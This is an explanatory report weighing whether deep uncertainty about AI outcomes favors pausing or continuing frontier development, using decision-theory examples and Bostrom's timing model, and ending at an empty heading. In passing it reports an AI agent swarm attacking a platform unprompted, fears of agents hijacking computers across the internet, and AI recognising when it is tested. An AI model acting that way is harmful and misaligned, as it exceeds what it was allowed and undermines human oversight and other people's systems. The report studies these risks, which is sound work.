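# Whether deep uncertainty about AI outcomes favors pausing or proceeding

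## What is being decided, and what deep uncertainty means

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train at great expense. Since 2023, researchers, executives and politicians have publicly debated whether these companies should keep making the systems more capable or pause first. Much of the debate is about specific dangers and benefits, but people on both sides also support their position by pointing out that nobody knows how advanced AI will turn out.

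The best-known statement of the cautious view is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. It argued that nobody, including the developers, could understand, predict or reliably control the systems that laboratories were racing to build. It proposed that developers build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, with more confidence required when the potential effects are larger. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) agreed that the effects of AI were unpredictable but recommended going ahead, as people did with fire and the printing press.

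In late 2026, whether to pause or proceed is a practical choice. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* because AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among those who agreed with his call, but the heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia did not (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). President Trump then received the industry at the White House on terms that Basu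 (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up as pressing ahead and self-policing. By November, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and some wanted training to end altogether.

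### The options

The word "pause" covers policies that have little in common. When the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI in 2023, all the participants thought AI was dangerous, but according to *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the debate, they could not agree on what a pause was, whether it was possible or whether it would help. There are at least five options to distinguish.

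Proceeding means developing and deploying more capable AI without a deliberate delay. Its defenders think it can be done carefully. Huamani reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta believes every laboratory already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models only as fast as it safely can. Jensen Huang of Nvidia thinks market forces are enough without new laws, because a company will hold a product back until it is confident that customers will appreciate it.

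Slowing means that development continues at a lower speed. Amodei calls this "pacing" and insists that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to align their models (make their behavior match what people intend) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Sam Altman of OpenAI likewise expects progress to stay rapid, though slower than it could have been. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo, formalizes the idea as a cap on how far a developer may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as information comes in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei supports speed limits but calls stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable. So an argument that shows only that full speed is unwise does not show that anyone should pause.

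A temporary pause is a halt that people expect to end. The standard case is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which called for a public, verifiable halt that included all the key actors, with a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published nine days later, added that the institute was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market. A single company can also hold back by itself to a limited extent, but this does not pause the field. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

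A conditional pause can have conditions for starting or for ending. Anthropic set a condition for starting when it said, in a statement that the writer Robin Sloan quotes, that it expects it would slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A pause could also start when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability the developers named in advance. The Future of Life Institute set conditions for ending in its 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outstrips people at nearly everything. It called for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The prohibition would be permanent if those conditions were never met. The 2023 letter is less clear than it looks about when a pause would end, because it combines a halt of at least six months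 with an undated rule that confidence must come before development.

In their July 2026 statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the laboratory employees said that society may need "the option to buy time". Someone can want that option without wanting to use it yet.

The last option is a permanent stop, which few people explicitly ask for. Senator Bernie Sanders wants an immediate halt and a ban on superintelligence, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), but a later legislature can lift a ban, so whether it would be permanent depends on future politics. People who worry equally about AI disagree about how long a stop would last. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a world that stopped AI is unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting. Others oppose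 even a short halt because they expect it to become permanent.

Some objections also apply to only some of these options. When Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training in November 2026, the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel*. That is a serious objection to a ban that every developer in the world must obey, but it doesn't apply to a company delaying its own next model.

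In this report, pausing means temporarily halting work to make frontier AI more capable, after which development may resume or stop for good. Proceeding means continuing that work without deliberate delay.

### Risk, ambiguity and unawareness

"Nobody knows" can describe at least three conditions, and they call for different reasoning.

Suppose a commuter has taken the same train for ten years and found it late about one morning in ten. She does not know whether it will be late tomorrow, but she knows the possible outcomes and can use her evidence to give each a probability. This situation is called risk, and insurers and casinos handle it routinely.

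Now she moves abroad and has to catch a train in a country whose railways she knows nothing about. The train will still be either on time or late, but her evidence no longer singles out one probability of its being late. This is called ambiguity, Knightian uncertainty (after the economist Frank Knight) or deep uncertainty. One way to describe her state of mind is by the set of all probabilities she regards as compatible with her evidence, here everything from 0.05 to 0.5. If the set ran only from 0.09 to 0.11, she could treat the case as ordinary risk and lose little, whereas complete ignorance would be the whole range from 0 to 1. Most people who say that nobody knows how AI will turn out mean something in between, but they seldom say how wide a range they have in mind.

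On the day, the train arrives on time, but she misses her stop because the platform is shorter than the train and the doors of her carriage stay shut. She had not assigned this outcome any probability, because it was not on her list. This third condition is unawareness, which means that nobody has listed some of the outcomes that matter. A person can suspect that her list is incomplete and add "something else", but she cannot weigh it as she weighs being late, because she cannot say how good or bad it would be.

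AI presents all of these at once. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. That outcome is on the list, but there is no record of similar cases from which to estimate its probability, so it falls under ambiguity. The employees' statement that nobody can easily predict how much automating AI research will speed up progress also concerns ambiguity. Nobody can give a current example of unawareness, because naming an outcome adds it to the list.

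### Symmetric and lopsided arguments

Both camps appeal to the same ignorance. We can test whether that appeal supports one side over the other by swapping "pause" and "proceed" in the argument and checking whether the premises still hold.

If an argument's premises stay equally plausible when pausing and proceeding are swapped, the argument is symmetric and supports neither policy. For example, someone might argue that nobody knows what more capable AI will do, so proceeding gambles with everyone's future, which nobody has the right to do. The swapped version is that nobody knows what the world will be like if it goes without more capable AI for some years (which diseases doctors will fail to cure, which government will get the technology first), so pausing gambles with everyone's future, which nobody has the right to do. The second version is about as good as the first, so anyone persuaded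 by only one of them is relying on a premise that is in neither.

An argument is lopsided if it fails when the two policies are swapped because one of its premises is true of only one of them. Grace's argument is lopsided because she holds that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with the stakes of regulating it too little. She compares people who fear an endless stop to a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out because he might never get warm again. If the policies were swapped, her premise would make too little regulation the trivial error, which she denies. Some arguments for proceeding are lopsided too. Amodei's first reason against a pause is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and a halt in the democracies would give those states time to catch up that continuing would not.

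A lopsided argument can still be unsound. Grace may be wrong about the stakes, and Amodei may be wrong about what rival governments would do. But each claims to know something, and their arguments rest on those claims rather than on ignorance.

The rule in the 2023 letter shows how easily the two kinds are confused. Under that rule, developers may build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be good. The reverse rule would be that governments may halt AI only once they are confident that the effects of halting will be good. If the ignorance is deep enough, neither policy meets its own standard, and the outcome depends entirely on which side has to meet one. The letter also requires more confidence when the potential effects are larger. That requirement could break the tie, but it favors a pause only if a pause has smaller potential effects than the next generation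 of models. This is easy to believe of a six-month pause, but harder to believe of a halt that lasts until everyone is confident.

### A running example

A small numerical example lets readers check such claims. Suppose that advanced AI is either beneficial or dangerous, and nobody yet knows which. Stopping permanently is worth 0. Proceeding is worth +100 if AI is beneficial and −400 if it is dangerous. Pausing subtracts 10 from the value in every case, and afterward one may proceed or stop.

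| Course of action | AI is beneficial | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for good at once | 0 | 0 |
| Proceed at once | +100 | −400 |
| Pause, then proceed | +90 | −410 |
| Pause, then stop | −10 | −10 |

Let *p* be the probability that AI is dangerous, and 1 − *p* the probability that it is beneficial. Let *q* be the probability that the pause reveals which case holds. With probability 1 − *q*, the pause reveals nothing, and the decision-maker faces the same choice with the same information after losing 10 units. The pause never indicates the wrong case.

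The numbers are illustrative, and later sections change them. Nobody has measured the value of advanced AI in these units, which are meaningful only for comparing the outcomes with one another. The zero is a reference point for the other values and does not imply that a world without more capable AI would be neither good nor bad. Someone who expects that world to go badly, through pandemics or wars that AI might have prevented, would raise both entries for proceeding. The example also makes the possible loss four times the possible gain, which is a substantive claim about AI that does not follow from ignorance. A reader who thinks the ratio should be reversed can use +400 and −100 and follow the same steps.

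Under risk, *p* in the table is a single number that the evidence supports. Under ambiguity, *p* is a range, say from 0.05 to 0.5, and *q* may be a range too, since what we would learn from a pause is hardly clearer than what AI will do. Under unawareness, the table is missing a column whose entries nobody can fill in.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model has much the same structure as the running example. A technology is either good or bad, and its value is zero if nobody develops it. As development scales up, the value rises if the technology is good and falls if it is bad, and the scale can never be reduced. The running example allows only all or nothing, but in their model scale varies by degrees, so slowing is a possible policy. People in their model also learn about the technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, whereas in the running example people learn only by pausing. However, everyone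 in their model starts with the same single probability that the technology is good, so there is no ambiguity about *p*.

The example also treats *p* as fixed, so that AI is either dangerous or not and a pause can at most reveal which. Amodei thinks it is a mistake to see building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the size of the danger depends on how carefully people build it. Koh and Sanguanmoo show how to allow for this by letting a bad technology turn into a good one over time, at a rate that stays the same or falls as the technology grows in scale. In the table, a pause that worked this way would move some of the probability out of the right-hand column, as well as revealing whether that column is the true one.

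## What ignorance alone can and cannot show

Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can foresee what AI will do in the long run, and that this is a reason to give little weight to any particular prediction of disaster. He argued this in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution.

Cowen's evidence comes from history. At the start of printing and of the fossil fuel era, nobody had any real idea of the changes to come. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and Cowen suggests it contributed to the wars of religion. Still, he thinks anyone replaying history would choose to have it. People can imperfectly forecast the short-term effects of a radical technology, but nobody is good at forecasting the long-term effects, whether they run an AI company or warn about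 extinction.

Cowen concludes from this that the right attitude is "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. Extinction from AI is a distant possibility, but so is every other future anyone can describe. He also warns that the longer people reason about a wide-open future, the more pessimistic they become, whatever that future is really like. This is because destroying is easier than creating, so it is easier to describe how everything might blow up than how a whole society would adapt to a new technology.

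Cowen argues that pausing AI would not prevent upheaval. This is his answer to the objection that proceeding is like boarding a plane without knowing whether it can land. Most living Americans have known only a period in which their country was dominant and technology changed slowly, and he thinks that period is ending anyway. He therefore sees the choice as whether to have the benefits of AI along with the upheaval. He expects those benefits to be immense, hopes that AI will prolong American leadership, and sees no prospect of an international agreement to wait. He also supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

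A thorough agnostic could not make all of these claims. Cowen's statement that the good will considerably outweigh the bad is a long-run forecast about a radical technology. His claims about benefits and rivals may be right, but he needs some knowledge to support them.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%, so he thought humanity would probably survive, but he objected to this inference. He could not find a strong version of it, so he tried out three possible readings.

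Perhaps Cowen means that hardly anything ever threatens to kill all of humanity, so without strong evidence we should assume that AI won't. That argument relies on a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody has any idea what will happen, but it would be odd to conclude that the ship is nothing to worry about. We have no past starships from which to take a base rate, and no past cases of building an AI more capable than people.

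We can estimate the risk of extinction from the closest past cases, but the estimate depends on which cases we choose. Alexander points out that people have made about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, and none killed everyone. He also notes that a more intelligent species has succeeded a less intelligent one about a dozen times in human ancestry and, on his account, wiped it out each time. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from a short record by adding one imaginary case of each outcome. It gives a chance of extinction of 1/102, or about 1%, based on the inventions, and 13/14, or about 93%, based on the species.

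Neither group of cases, or reference class, fits AI well. Earlier inventions could not make plans, and australopithecines did not design their successors or train them to be helpful. The record of inventions also could not have included human extinction, since nobody would have been left to keep it. Choosing between the two classes means deciding whether advanced AI is more like a tool or a rival species, which is much of what people disagree about. Alexander notes that members of the forum LessWrong call arguing over which class applies "reference class tennis" and think nobody can win it.

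Another reading is that extinction is only one of a great many possible futures. Estimating its risk by counting those futures assumes they are all equally likely, and a list of possibilities doesn't support that. If we list a hundred things the aliens might want, such as to study us, convert us or trade with us, and only one involves killing us, the risk comes out at 1%. If we list two hundred and still only one involves killing us, the estimate falls to 0.5%.

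The last reading is that we should assign a danger zero probability until someone proves it is real. Alexander compares this to early statements about the coronavirus. Before anyone had studied whether it could spread between people, doctors told everyone to relax because there was no evidence that it could, and they dismissed calls for quarantine and other precautions. There was also no evidence that it couldn't. In such a situation people have to make a best guess, and a probability of zero is rarely a good one.

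These objections succeed, but they don't answer Cowen's warning that disaster is easier to describe than adaptation. That warning is a fair reason to distrust someone who grows more confident of doom the longer they argue about it, though we can't tell from it how far to lower the estimate. But Cowen also says that most people alive today cannot truly imagine living through radical change because they never have, and this could easily lead them to underestimate how badly things can go.

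### Why ignorance does not mean fifty percent

Alexander concludes that we should give a probability of 50% to a statement we are totally uncertain about, such as "bloxors are greeblic", and that anyone who gives another number must be relying on some information. This is a form of the principle of indifference, by which we treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favor one. But the probability we get depends on how we divide up the possibilities.

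In the running example, proceeding is worth +100 if AI is beneficial and −400 if it is dangerous. Its expected value is the average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities. If we divide the future into "beneficial" and "dangerous" and give each a probability of 1/2, the expected value is −150.

Suppose one person thinks AI will be dangerous only if three things happen: AI systems acquire aims that nobody intended, they become able to overpower people, and nobody stops them in time. He knows nothing about whether any of these will happen, so he treats all eight combinations of them happening or not as equally likely. Only one combination is dangerous, so he puts the chance of danger at one in eight. Another person thinks AI will be beneficial only if developers align it, governments prevent its misuse, and economies adjust to it. She knows just as little and reasons the same way,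 so she puts the chance of benefit at one in eight.

| Way of dividing the future | Probability of danger | Expected value of proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial or dangerous | 1/2 | −150 |
| Dangerous only if three things all go wrong | 1/8 | +37.5 |
| Beneficial only if three things all go right | 7/8 | −337.5 |

Stopping for good is worth 0, so the man would proceed and his neighbor would not. They have learned the same things about AI but described it differently, and both descriptions are common in real arguments about AI risk.

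Alexander's objection to counting the aliens' possible motives therefore applies to his own rule, which counts two possibilities instead of a hundred. He is right that someone who puts the risk at 1% should explain why, but so should someone who puts it at 50%. (His own estimate for AI was 33%, which he said he reached by thinking about the question a lot.) The whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1 represents total ignorance better than 50% does, but making a decision from that range requires a further rule, such as planning for the worst probability in it.

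Some people would rather not give a probability, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks this explains many failures of communication about AI. A person following what he calls inside view norms can have a detailed picture of how AI will develop and state the probability it implies, even if it is extreme. People following Knightian norms distrust such numbers for unprecedented events, because the hardest part of thinking about the future is often knowing which questions to ask. Someone who sees almost no way for humanity to survive might then report a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of catastrophe, depending on how likely they think it is that their whole way of thinking is mistaken. Ngo advises them to describe their picture instead of giving the number.

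This is good advice for a conversation. Ngo also thinks the choice of norms often makes little difference to what anyone should do, but that seems too optimistic for the choice between pausing and proceeding. In the running example, proceeding is worth +50 at a 10% chance of danger and −350 at 90%. Two people with the same picture of AI could support opposite policies because one trusts it less.

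### Inferring danger from ignorance

The opposite mistake is to conclude from the same ignorance that AI is dangerous. People can make it in the same ways, by choosing successor species as the reference class, by counting the ways in which AI could go wrong, or by assuming that AI is dangerous until someone proves it safe. (Who should bear the burden of proof is a question about policy, and the answer to it does not make danger any more likely.)

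Arguments that count possibilities usually count the aims an AI system might have. They hold that far more of these aims would be bad for people than good, so a system whose aims nobody knows will almost certainly have bad ones. This follows only if training selects aims more or less blindly. There may be evidence that it does, but it would have to come from studying training, because counting the possible aims doesn't show how training selects among them.

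Everyone predicts AI badly, and that alone should, if anything, make confident people less confident, whether they are sure of doom or of safety. How far each should move, and toward what probability, depends on what they would believe without their favorite theory.

In a better argument for caution, ignorance is one of the causes of the danger. If engineers cannot predict when a system will gain a new ability, or when it will start to recognize that they are testing it, they will struggle to control it. On this view, the difficulty of predicting AI is a reason to be more pessimistic about it. The argument depends on whether people need foresight to make a technology safe. Engineers have to foresee most of an airliner's failures before passengers board, but people managed without foresight with fire and printing because they could survive the first disasters and learn from them. So we need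 to know whether people could recover from the first serious failure of advanced AI, and we cannot work that out from ignorance alone.

### When unknown effects cancel out

Perhaps the things nobody can foresee cancel out, and we can decide based on what we know. Philosophers have examined this idea in ordinary ethics, where it applies to almost every action. James Lenman argued that we are almost entirely clueless about the consequences of our actions, which is a problem for anyone who judges actions by their consequences. In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves replied that the problem has a simple form and a complex one, and that the simple form is harmless.

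Suppose a driver stops to let a stranger cross the road. The delay slightly changes whom each of them meets that day and, years later, which children are born. One of those children might become a tyrant, but a tyrant is just as likely to be born if the driver keeps going. In cases like this, called simple cluelessness, every terrible unforeseen effect of stopping that the driver can imagine has an equally likely opposite, so the driver can ignore them all. The principle of indifference works here because the two options are alike in every respect that affects the chance of a tyrant being born.

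In complex cluelessness, the options differ in ways that give us some reasons to think one would tend to have better unforeseen effects and other reasons to think the other would, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), a short reply to Greaves, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. Even if the line between the two forms is blurred, there are clear cases of each.

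A pause on frontier AI would have effects of both kinds. It would change which researchers happen to meet and what they talk about, and we have no reason to think these accidents would favor either policy. *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, an entry in a 2026 essay competition, sets out the main systematic effects, which point in different directions. A pause would give safety researchers time to catch up and give governments and the public time to prepare. But reckless developers might ignore it, and other developers' work might pile up and come out all at once when the pause ended, leaving less time to handle it than steady progress would have.

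In the running example, such reasons can leave the answer open. Suppose everyone proceeds after a pause, and the pause changes the probability of danger by an unknown amount, between a fall of 10 percentage points and a rise of 5. Each percentage point changes the expected value by 5 units, because the gap between a beneficial outcome and a dangerous one is 500. After subtracting the 10 units lost by pausing, pausing first is anywhere from 40 units better to 35 units worse than proceeding at once. Unless we can narrow the range, we cannot tell from these reasons which policy is better.

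The essay responds to an argument by Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and credits him with the example of a pause. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) works through the related case of AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems from doing harm even if their aims are bad. He supposes that working on AI control might lower the probability of a permanent takeover by a rogue AI by up to 2 percentage points, or raise it by up to 1 point, for instance by making AI companies complacent. He says that he made these numbers up, and that this is the point, because no evidence justifies a narrower range. He counts one option as better than another only if it does better on every reasonable choice of numbers. By that standard, AI control is neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

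*From Cluelessness to Clarity* objects that DiGiovanni chose this standard and that it is very strict, since a single unfavorable scenario can prevent a verdict. It proposes comparing the worst outcome of each option instead. Applying this rule to a pause still produces a tie, because the paper finds the two worst cases about equally severe.

Everything beyond the known reasons cancels for the driver, but we can't assume that it does for AI. DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also titled *Cluelessness*, argues that not knowing which way a set of effects points is different from knowing that it is evenly balanced. Each new consideration should change what people expect of those they haven't discovered. The considerations they already have may also be a skewed sample, because people who like to act may think more readily of the benefits of acting, and people who fear risk may think more readily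 of the harms. Cowen's point about how easy it is to describe destruction concerns this kind of bias.

In the comments on *Announcing cluelessness critiques competition*, a reader replied that a newly discovered effect is just new information, so people should revise their estimates when they find one and can count genuine unknowns as zero until then. Neither view favors pausing or proceeding. If unknown effects cancel out, the choice depends on the known reasons, but if they are too uncertain to weigh, they may outweigh those reasons and leave no basis for choosing. The disagreement is still open. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) reported in *Results* that the competition drew 76 essays and that the judges, who included DiGiovanni, withheld the top prize.

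DiGiovanni's conclusion applies only to someone who gives weight to all the consequences of an action, however distant, for everyone in the universe. He accepts that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people. A government that mainly wants to protect its citizens over the next ten years has an easier problem, though it may still be hard.

### Falling back on the near term

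In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, said he was quite uncertain about the costs and benefits of a brief pause. He later debated a supporter of delay who argued that it is prudent to wait because the long-run stakes are so large and uncertain. Barnett replied that AI systems might develop better values than people have, in which case delay would risk entrenching worse values and the same large stakes would favor speed. He thought there was about as much evidence for this assumption about AI values as for the opposite one.

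He concluded that we should base policy on the most immediate and concrete trade-offs, above all how delay would affect people alive now, rather than on a slight advantage in such a contest. If a 51% chance that delay is beneficial were enough to justify a pause, new clever arguments would keep reversing the policy.

Barnett illustrated this with an example in which AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and a ten-year pause would halve it. About 68 million people would die in each of those years, and medicine developed with AI could have saved them. The pause would then result in 680 million deaths, or about 8.3% of the world's population, while cutting everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe by one percentage point. A critic agreed that pausing would be bad if it reduced the risk by less than about one percentage point a year and if future generations counted for nothing,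 but he expected a considerably larger reduction.

Barnett's warning about fragile arguments is sensible, but leaving long-run effects out of the calculation because they are hard to predict has the same result as valuing them at zero, and nobody has shown that they are zero. Barnett also needs to separate predictable effects from speculative ones, which is hard. Medicine that could save everyone who would otherwise die is as unprecedented as an AI takeover, and a takeover could kill the same people within the same ten years. Both depend on what advanced AI will be like. A supporter of a pause could accept the restriction to the near term and still point to the danger Amodei describes, of AI agents seizing computers across the internet within a year. Barnett's calculation favors proceeding because of his estimates of the medical gains and of what a pause would achieve, and people can argue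 about those estimates directly.

### Exchanging the two policies

Barnett applied the symmetry test when he turned his opponent's argument around. To use the test on a longer argument, we write out the premises and swap "pausing" and "proceeding" in one premise at a time. If a premise no longer holds after the swap, the argument depends on that premise, and supporters need evidence for it.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) uses a similar method to correct for status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for things as they are. Its main example is a technology for raising human intelligence. Someone who objects to both raising and lowering a quantity needs to explain why the present level is the best one nearby. That is unlikely, given how many levels are possible. The LessWrong entry *Reversal test* applies this to lifespan. People who oppose longer lives should either welcome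 shorter ones or give strong reasons for thinking that the current length is right.

Under the reversal test, someone who opposes slowing AI down should say whether going faster would be better still, and if not, why competition between a few companies has produced just the right speed. Likewise, someone who wants to freeze AI at today's level should say whether removing last year's models would be an improvement. There can be good answers. For example, people have some experience living with existing models but none with the next ones, and withdrawing a tool that millions of people use would also have drawbacks. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked one way of justifying the status quo, and that their test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought.

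The two tests detect different mistakes. Someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible has no attachment to the status quo, so he passes the reversal test. But he can still argue that we should speed up because nobody knows what AI will do, and exchanging the policies shows the flaw in that argument.

Someone could use Cowen's reasoning to argue for a pause. They would say that nobody has ever foreseen the long-run effects of holding back a radical technology, and that every specific story about what a pause would lead to is improbable, including the one in which China takes the lead, so such stories should not impress us much and we should pause. These premises are about as good as Cowen's, so his agnosticism supports neither policy. Neither does his claim that the old stability is ending anyway, because it would end under either policy. His case for proceeding depends on two other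 claims, which can't be reversed in this way. One is historical. Fire and printing were worth having, and few people would say that societies have generally done well by refusing such inventions. The other is that AI will bring immense benefits, and a pause offers nothing comparable. Alexander's point about successor species directly challenges the historical one.

The 2023 letter rests on the premise that nobody can understand, predict or reliably control the most powerful AI systems. Nobody can fully understand or predict the effects of a worldwide pause either, so that part of the premise also applies to pausing. The part about control applies less easily, because a government that dislikes the results of a pause can lift it, whereas a laboratory that loses control of a powerful system may never regain it. If that is right, the letter offers a reason to pause, since a mistaken pause is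 easier to undo than a loss of control. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is the main difficulty for this argument, because lifting a pause would not win back a lead that a rival had gained during it.

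## Expected value: how much danger the benefits can justify

Anyone who does settle on a probability of danger, *p*, can weigh it against the benefits by calculating an expected value. In the running example, proceeding is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 400*p*, or 100 − 500*p*, and stopping for good is worth 0. Proceeding is better if *p* is below the break-even probability of 20% and worse if it is above. The break-even probability equals the possible gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, here 100/(100 + 400). If the stakes were +400 and −100, it would be 80%.

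Each percentage point of danger lowers the value of proceeding by the same 5 units, so only the average of someone's estimates affects the answer. Suppose one adviser is sure that the chance of danger is 10%, and another thinks it is equally likely to be 0% or 20%. The first values proceeding at +50. The second values it at +100 if the chance is 0% and at 0 if it is 20%, which also averages +50.

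Disliking risk makes no difference here, because both advisers put the chance of ending up in the dangerous column at one in ten. The second adviser's doubt would matter only if she disliked doubt itself, or if she could find out which figure was right before deciding. If the 10% already allows for the risk being higher, someone who argues for pausing because it might be higher is counting that possibility twice. Someone who argues for proceeding because the risk might be lower makes the same mistake if the 10% already allows for that.

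Uncertainty about the size of the stakes can also be averaged, but the average can be far above the central estimate. If the loss is equally likely to be 40 or 4,000, it averages 2,020, and with a gain of 100 the break-even probability falls from 20% to about 5%. Not knowing how bad a disaster would be can therefore be a reason for caution. But if the gain is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000, it averages 505, which raises the break-even probability to 56% when the loss is 400. If both the gain and the loss are uncertain in these ways, the break-even probability is 20% again.

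### How utility curves

The values in the running example measure how good each outcome is, not how much money or how many years of life it contains. Most people benefit less from an extra dollar when they are rich than when they are poor. Economists show this by plotting utility (how good an outcome is for someone) against consumption, and they describe how much the curve bends with a single number, called curvature here.

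With a curvature of 0, the line is straight, and the second million dollars is worth as much as the first. With a curvature of 1, called logarithmic utility, doubling someone's consumption halves the worth of an extra dollar, and every doubling adds the same amount of utility. With a curvature of 2, doubling consumption cuts the worth of an extra dollar to a quarter. Each doubling adds only half as much utility as the one before, so utility has a ceiling. Any curvature above 1 produces such a ceiling.

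A household living on $40,000 a year might be offered an even chance of living on $20,000 or $80,000 instead. The gamble averages $50,000, so a household with no curvature would accept it. At a curvature of 1 the household would be indifferent, and at 2 it would refuse. Curvature therefore makes a wide spread of possible outcomes count against an option. This counts against proceeding only if proceeding has the wider spread, and a world without more capable AI could also turn out very well or very badly.

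### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He objects to comparing it to Russian roulette because anyone can safely decline to play that game. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and reverse the aging that kill most of them.

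His first model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people now alive will live another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If the launch fails, which has probability *x*, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

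(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. This is the break-even calculation from the running example with different stakes, a gain of 1,360 years against a loss of 40.

Bostrom also gives a general formula. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is better if

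*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life instead of 1,360, the threshold would fall to 33%, or 67% if those lives were also twice as good. The 97% figure therefore depends heavily on the end of aging, but even a modest gain in lifespan would justify a risk that most people would find alarming.

### When to launch

A patient can also postpone surgery until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and safety research reduces it by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying at the ordinary rate. If *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls (5.1% for a fall of 5% a year), life expectancy is highest with a delay of

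*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the logarithm is negative, the best delay is zero. A year of waiting costs about 2.5% of people their chance of a very long life, because they die first, and in return it makes the launch safer for everyone else. It is worth waiting until those two effects balance. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
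|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Both very slow and very fast progress in safety research favor an early launch. When progress is slow, the deaths during a delay outweigh the reduction in risk. When it is fast, a short wait removes nearly all the danger, so waiting longer adds little. The longest delays are justified when progress is moderate. Uncertainty about the pace of safety research therefore doesn't clearly favor either a long pause or a short one.

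Bostrom then varies how people value future years. If they care less about years in the distant future, the best delay usually becomes longer, because the centuries they stand to gain count for less. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, the best delay becomes shorter. He also lets each added year of life be worth less than the one before, so that an extra decade means more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. He sets the curvature for this effect at 0.26, based on health economics, which lengthens the delays only moderately.

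A curvature of 0.26 is gentle, so a person with it would accept a 40% chance of dying immediately in return for doubling the rest of their life. Bostrom notes that few people would take such a bet at 50%, and many would surely refuse it at 40%. Researchers estimated the 0.26 figure from choices about ordinary lifespans, so it may be a poor guide to what people would risk to live a thousand years.

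In his last models, safety research speeds up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can study the system itself. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". So even a calculation that justifies very high risks can favor a late and fairly short pause. He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

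### Counting only people now alive

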